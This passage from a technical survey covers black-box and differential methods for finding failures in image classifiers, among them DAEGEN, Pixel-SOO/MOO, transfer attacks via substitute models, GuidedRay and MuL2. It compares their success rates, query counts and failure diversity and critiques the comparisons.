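DeepXplore needs gradients to search, but its oracle, a disagreement between networks, needs only their outputs. Matos Júnior, Cordeiro and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique*, kept a similar oracle and replaced the gradient search with hill climbing. Their tool, DAEGEN, takes the network under test and a second network for the same task. It sets one random pixel to a random value, queries both networks and keeps the change if it raises

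$$\left|f_1(x') - f_2(x')\right| - c\,\|x' - x\|_2$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the networks' outputs, $x$ is the seed and $x'$ the altered image. A larger $c$ favours smaller changes. DAEGEN reads only the top label and its probability from each network, and it stops at the first disagreement.

Matos Júnior and colleagues compared DAEGEN, limited to 50,000 queries per seed, with DeepXplore and DLFuzz. The table gives the share of seeds that led to a failure and the average time.

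| Method | MNIST | Udacity driving |
|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, lighting | 73.2%; 5.6 seconds | 36.6%; 11.0 seconds |
| DeepXplore, one rectangle | 83.1%; 6.5 seconds | 92.7%; 8.7 seconds |
| DeepXplore, dark patches | 62.4%; 7.3 seconds | 7.0%; 9.3 seconds |
| DLFuzz | 91.8%; 5.2 seconds | Not tested |
| DAEGEN | 100%; 0.4 seconds | 100%; 4.9 seconds |

DAEGEN's lead comes partly from being able to set any pixel to any value. DeepXplore's rules allow only changes that resemble poor lighting or a dirty lens, which may not fool the network. On MNIST, DAEGEN's perturbations were also larger on average than those of DLFuzz and two of the three DeepXplore versions.

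The difference in speed is doubtful too. Pei and colleagues, using the same model of graphics card, found that DeepXplore took less than a second to reach its first failure on either dataset. Matos Júnior and colleagues report times for DeepXplore that are roughly ten or more times as long, perhaps because they include starting the program. If Pei and colleagues' figures are used instead, DAEGEN is about as fast as DeepXplore on digits and much slower on driving.

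The experiment doesn't compare how varied the failures are. DeepXplore and DLFuzz can produce several failures from one input, but Matos Júnior and colleagues recorded only the first and didn't count wrong labels.

In a comparison of three black-box attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs, DAEGEN produced disagreements in 99.2% of cases, with an average of 950 queries. SimBA, which adds or subtracts fixed patterns, did so in 73.1% of cases with 559 queries. TREMBA, which searches a compressed space learned from another model, did so in 76.9% with 424.

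SimBA and TREMBA attack one network at a time, but an image counted as a success only if the second network gave a different answer. An image that fooled both networks in the same way counted as an unsuccessful attack, though a tester would want to know about it. DAEGEN's 950 queries also aren't comparable with BMI-FGSM's 86,000, because BMI-FGSM had to push the correct label out of the top five.

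### Searching for several things at once

BMI-FGSM evolves an approximation of the gradient. In 2023, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella used differential evolution without approximating a gradient. One version, Pixel-SOO, optimizes only for misclassification, while the other, Pixel-MOO, also minimizes the change to the image. On five image classifiers, both were more effective than BMI-FGSM. Pixel-SOO was faster, and Pixel-MOO made subtler changes.

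A search with two aims can keep every candidate that no other candidate beats on both. Suppose one candidate changes 10 pixels and lowers the true class's probability to 60%, another changes 40 pixels and lowers it to 30%, and a third changes 50 pixels and lowers it to 35%. The search keeps the first two and drops the third, which is worse than the second on both aims.

*Black Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi Objective Optimisation* (Williams, 2023) reports that, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a search of this kind with a low query budget beat the best white-box attacks that change only a few pixels, in both success rate and number of pixels changed. White-box access helps less when the allowed changes are large and discrete, because a gradient predicts the effect of a small change and these attacks change a few pixels by a lot.

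Candidates that trade off strength and subtlety differently may all produce the same wrong label. To find diverse failures, the tester has to make variety one of the search's aims, as *The Pursuit of Diversity* does for driving and walking agents.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues applied the same principle to choosing tests in DeepGD, which searches a pool of unlabelled images for a subset that varies in its features and contains images for which the network's predictions are uncertain. This reduces the number of images people have to label. DeepGD doesn't create inputs, so it can't reveal a failure category that the pool doesn't contain.

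### Borrowing another model's gradient

A tester without the target's gradients can run a white-box search on a substitute model and submit the resulting failures to the target. The substitute may be a public model for the same task or one that the tester trains on the target's answers. Once the substitute exists, testing each failure on the target takes one query.

Lin and colleagues measured how often this works by making adversarial examples for VGG-16 and testing them on two other ImageNet classifiers, Inception-V3 and ResNet-101. Of the examples made using MI-FGSM without a target label, 11.0% also fooled Inception-V3 and 12.3% fooled ResNet-101. At these rates, finding a failure by transfer takes about nine queries, far fewer than any of the searches above.

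BMI-FGSM's examples transferred about 29% to 30% of the time. Its perturbations averaged about eight times the size of MI-FGSM's, which may explain much of the difference in transfer rates. Transfer rates also vary with the models and data. On CIFAR-10, between 38% and 55% of MI-FGSM's targeted examples fooled three other networks, while the phone-app study by Zhou and colleagues found a rate of about 10%.

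The larger problem for a tester who wants variety is that only some failures transfer. An image found on the substitute fools the target only if both models are weak to that change, so a mistake peculiar to the target will rarely appear, however many images the tester submits. The target may also give the image a different wrong label than the substitute did. Lin and colleagues counted a targeted example as transferred if it caused any misbehaviour, even if the target didn't assign the intended label. On ImageNet, transferred examples often receive a label that the target already ranked in its top five for the original photograph, such as another breed of dog. Nine targeted searches on a substitute may therefore produce far fewer than nine categories on the target.

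The substitute can instead supply only the search directions. Tashiro and colleagues compute their randomly weighted output gradients on a substitute and use them in place of random noise to propose changes during a black-box attack. The search tests each proposal on the target, so a misleading gradient wastes queries but doesn't determine the result. On ImageNet, this halved the number of queries that the best existing black-box attacks needed. The proposals still favour directions that affect the substitute's outputs.

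### When the model returns only a label

BMI-FGSM and DAEGEN both need the model's output probabilities. Novelty search also needs them to detect when an image of a 9 is getting closer to being classified as a 7. If the model returns only a label, the search cannot distinguish one correctly classified image from another.

*GuidedRay* (2026) addresses targeted attacks under this restriction. It uses images of the target class to suggest directions in which to change the seed, each a list of plus and minus signs, and tests whether moving along them ever produces the target label. To measure whether $m$ directions $d_1, \dots, d_m$ are too alike, it averages the cosine similarity of every pair:

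$$\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

Identical directions score 1. Two sign directions that disagree on a quarter of the values score 0.5.

Variety matters here because similar directions tend to fail together. If each direction has a 1% chance of reaching the target, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 87% when they are independent, but still 1% when they are identical. *GuidedRay* warns against increasing diversity indiscriminately, since that discards useful hints from the target class. The search targets one label at a time, so a tester would have to repeat it for each label.

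Downing and Bultan, in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks* (2025), skip the search altogether. Their tool, MuL2, starts from many labelled images and adds random noise of a fixed total size:

$$x' = x + r\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

Here $g$ contains one random number per pixel and $r$ is the chosen distance. MuL2 moves any invalid pixel value back into range and runs the network on the noisy image. If the predicted label is wrong, MuL2 checks whether the image lies within $r$ of a seed from a different class. If so, the image may be ambiguous, and MuL2 doesn't count it as a failure.

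Sampling only at distance $r$ loses little. In 784 dimensions, about 86% of the volume within a distance of 4 lies beyond 3.99, so nearly all random points from the whole region would be close to its edge.

Downing and Bultan count both failures and kinds of failure, where a kind is a pair of one true label and one wrong label. Each run lasted two hours and used 1,000 seeds for the small networks and 2,000 for ImageNet.

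| Network | Failures | Kinds found | Kinds possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 10,798 | 56 | 90 |
| LeNet-5 | 554 | 16 | 90 |
| ResNet-20 | 1,655 | 29 | 90 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1,310 | 132 | 999,000 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 909 | 194 | 999,000 |

Inception-V3 had fewer failures than ResNet-50 but more kinds of failure, although the researchers used a different distance for each model. The ImageNet runs reached a tiny fraction of the possible kinds. Even making one attempt toward every wrong class from each of 2,000 seeds would take about two million targeted searches.

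Another test compared MuL2 with DeepHunter, which reads activations, on LeNet-5 with ten seeds. DeepHunter found new kinds of failure quickly for five minutes and then levelled off, while MuL2 kept finding more. MuL2 ended with fewer kinds than DeepHunter when the allowed distance was 9, but more when it was 9.5. The two tools also limit input changes in different ways, so the test doesn't rule out a benefit from reading activations.

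In another comparison, on ResNet-50, MuL2 found more failures, and more kinds of failure, in two hours than DeepRover, a black-box attack designed to use few queries. DeepRover searches for one failure from a chosen seed and then stops, whereas MuL2 can sample the same seed repeatedly.

Downing and Bultan fixed the running time and didn't report queries, so their results don't show which tool finds the most kinds of failure for a given budget when each query costs money. The closest comparison is Duan and colleagues' test of BayesWarp, which limited the number of altered images per seed. The version that used gradients did better in that test, but the results are unconfirmed.
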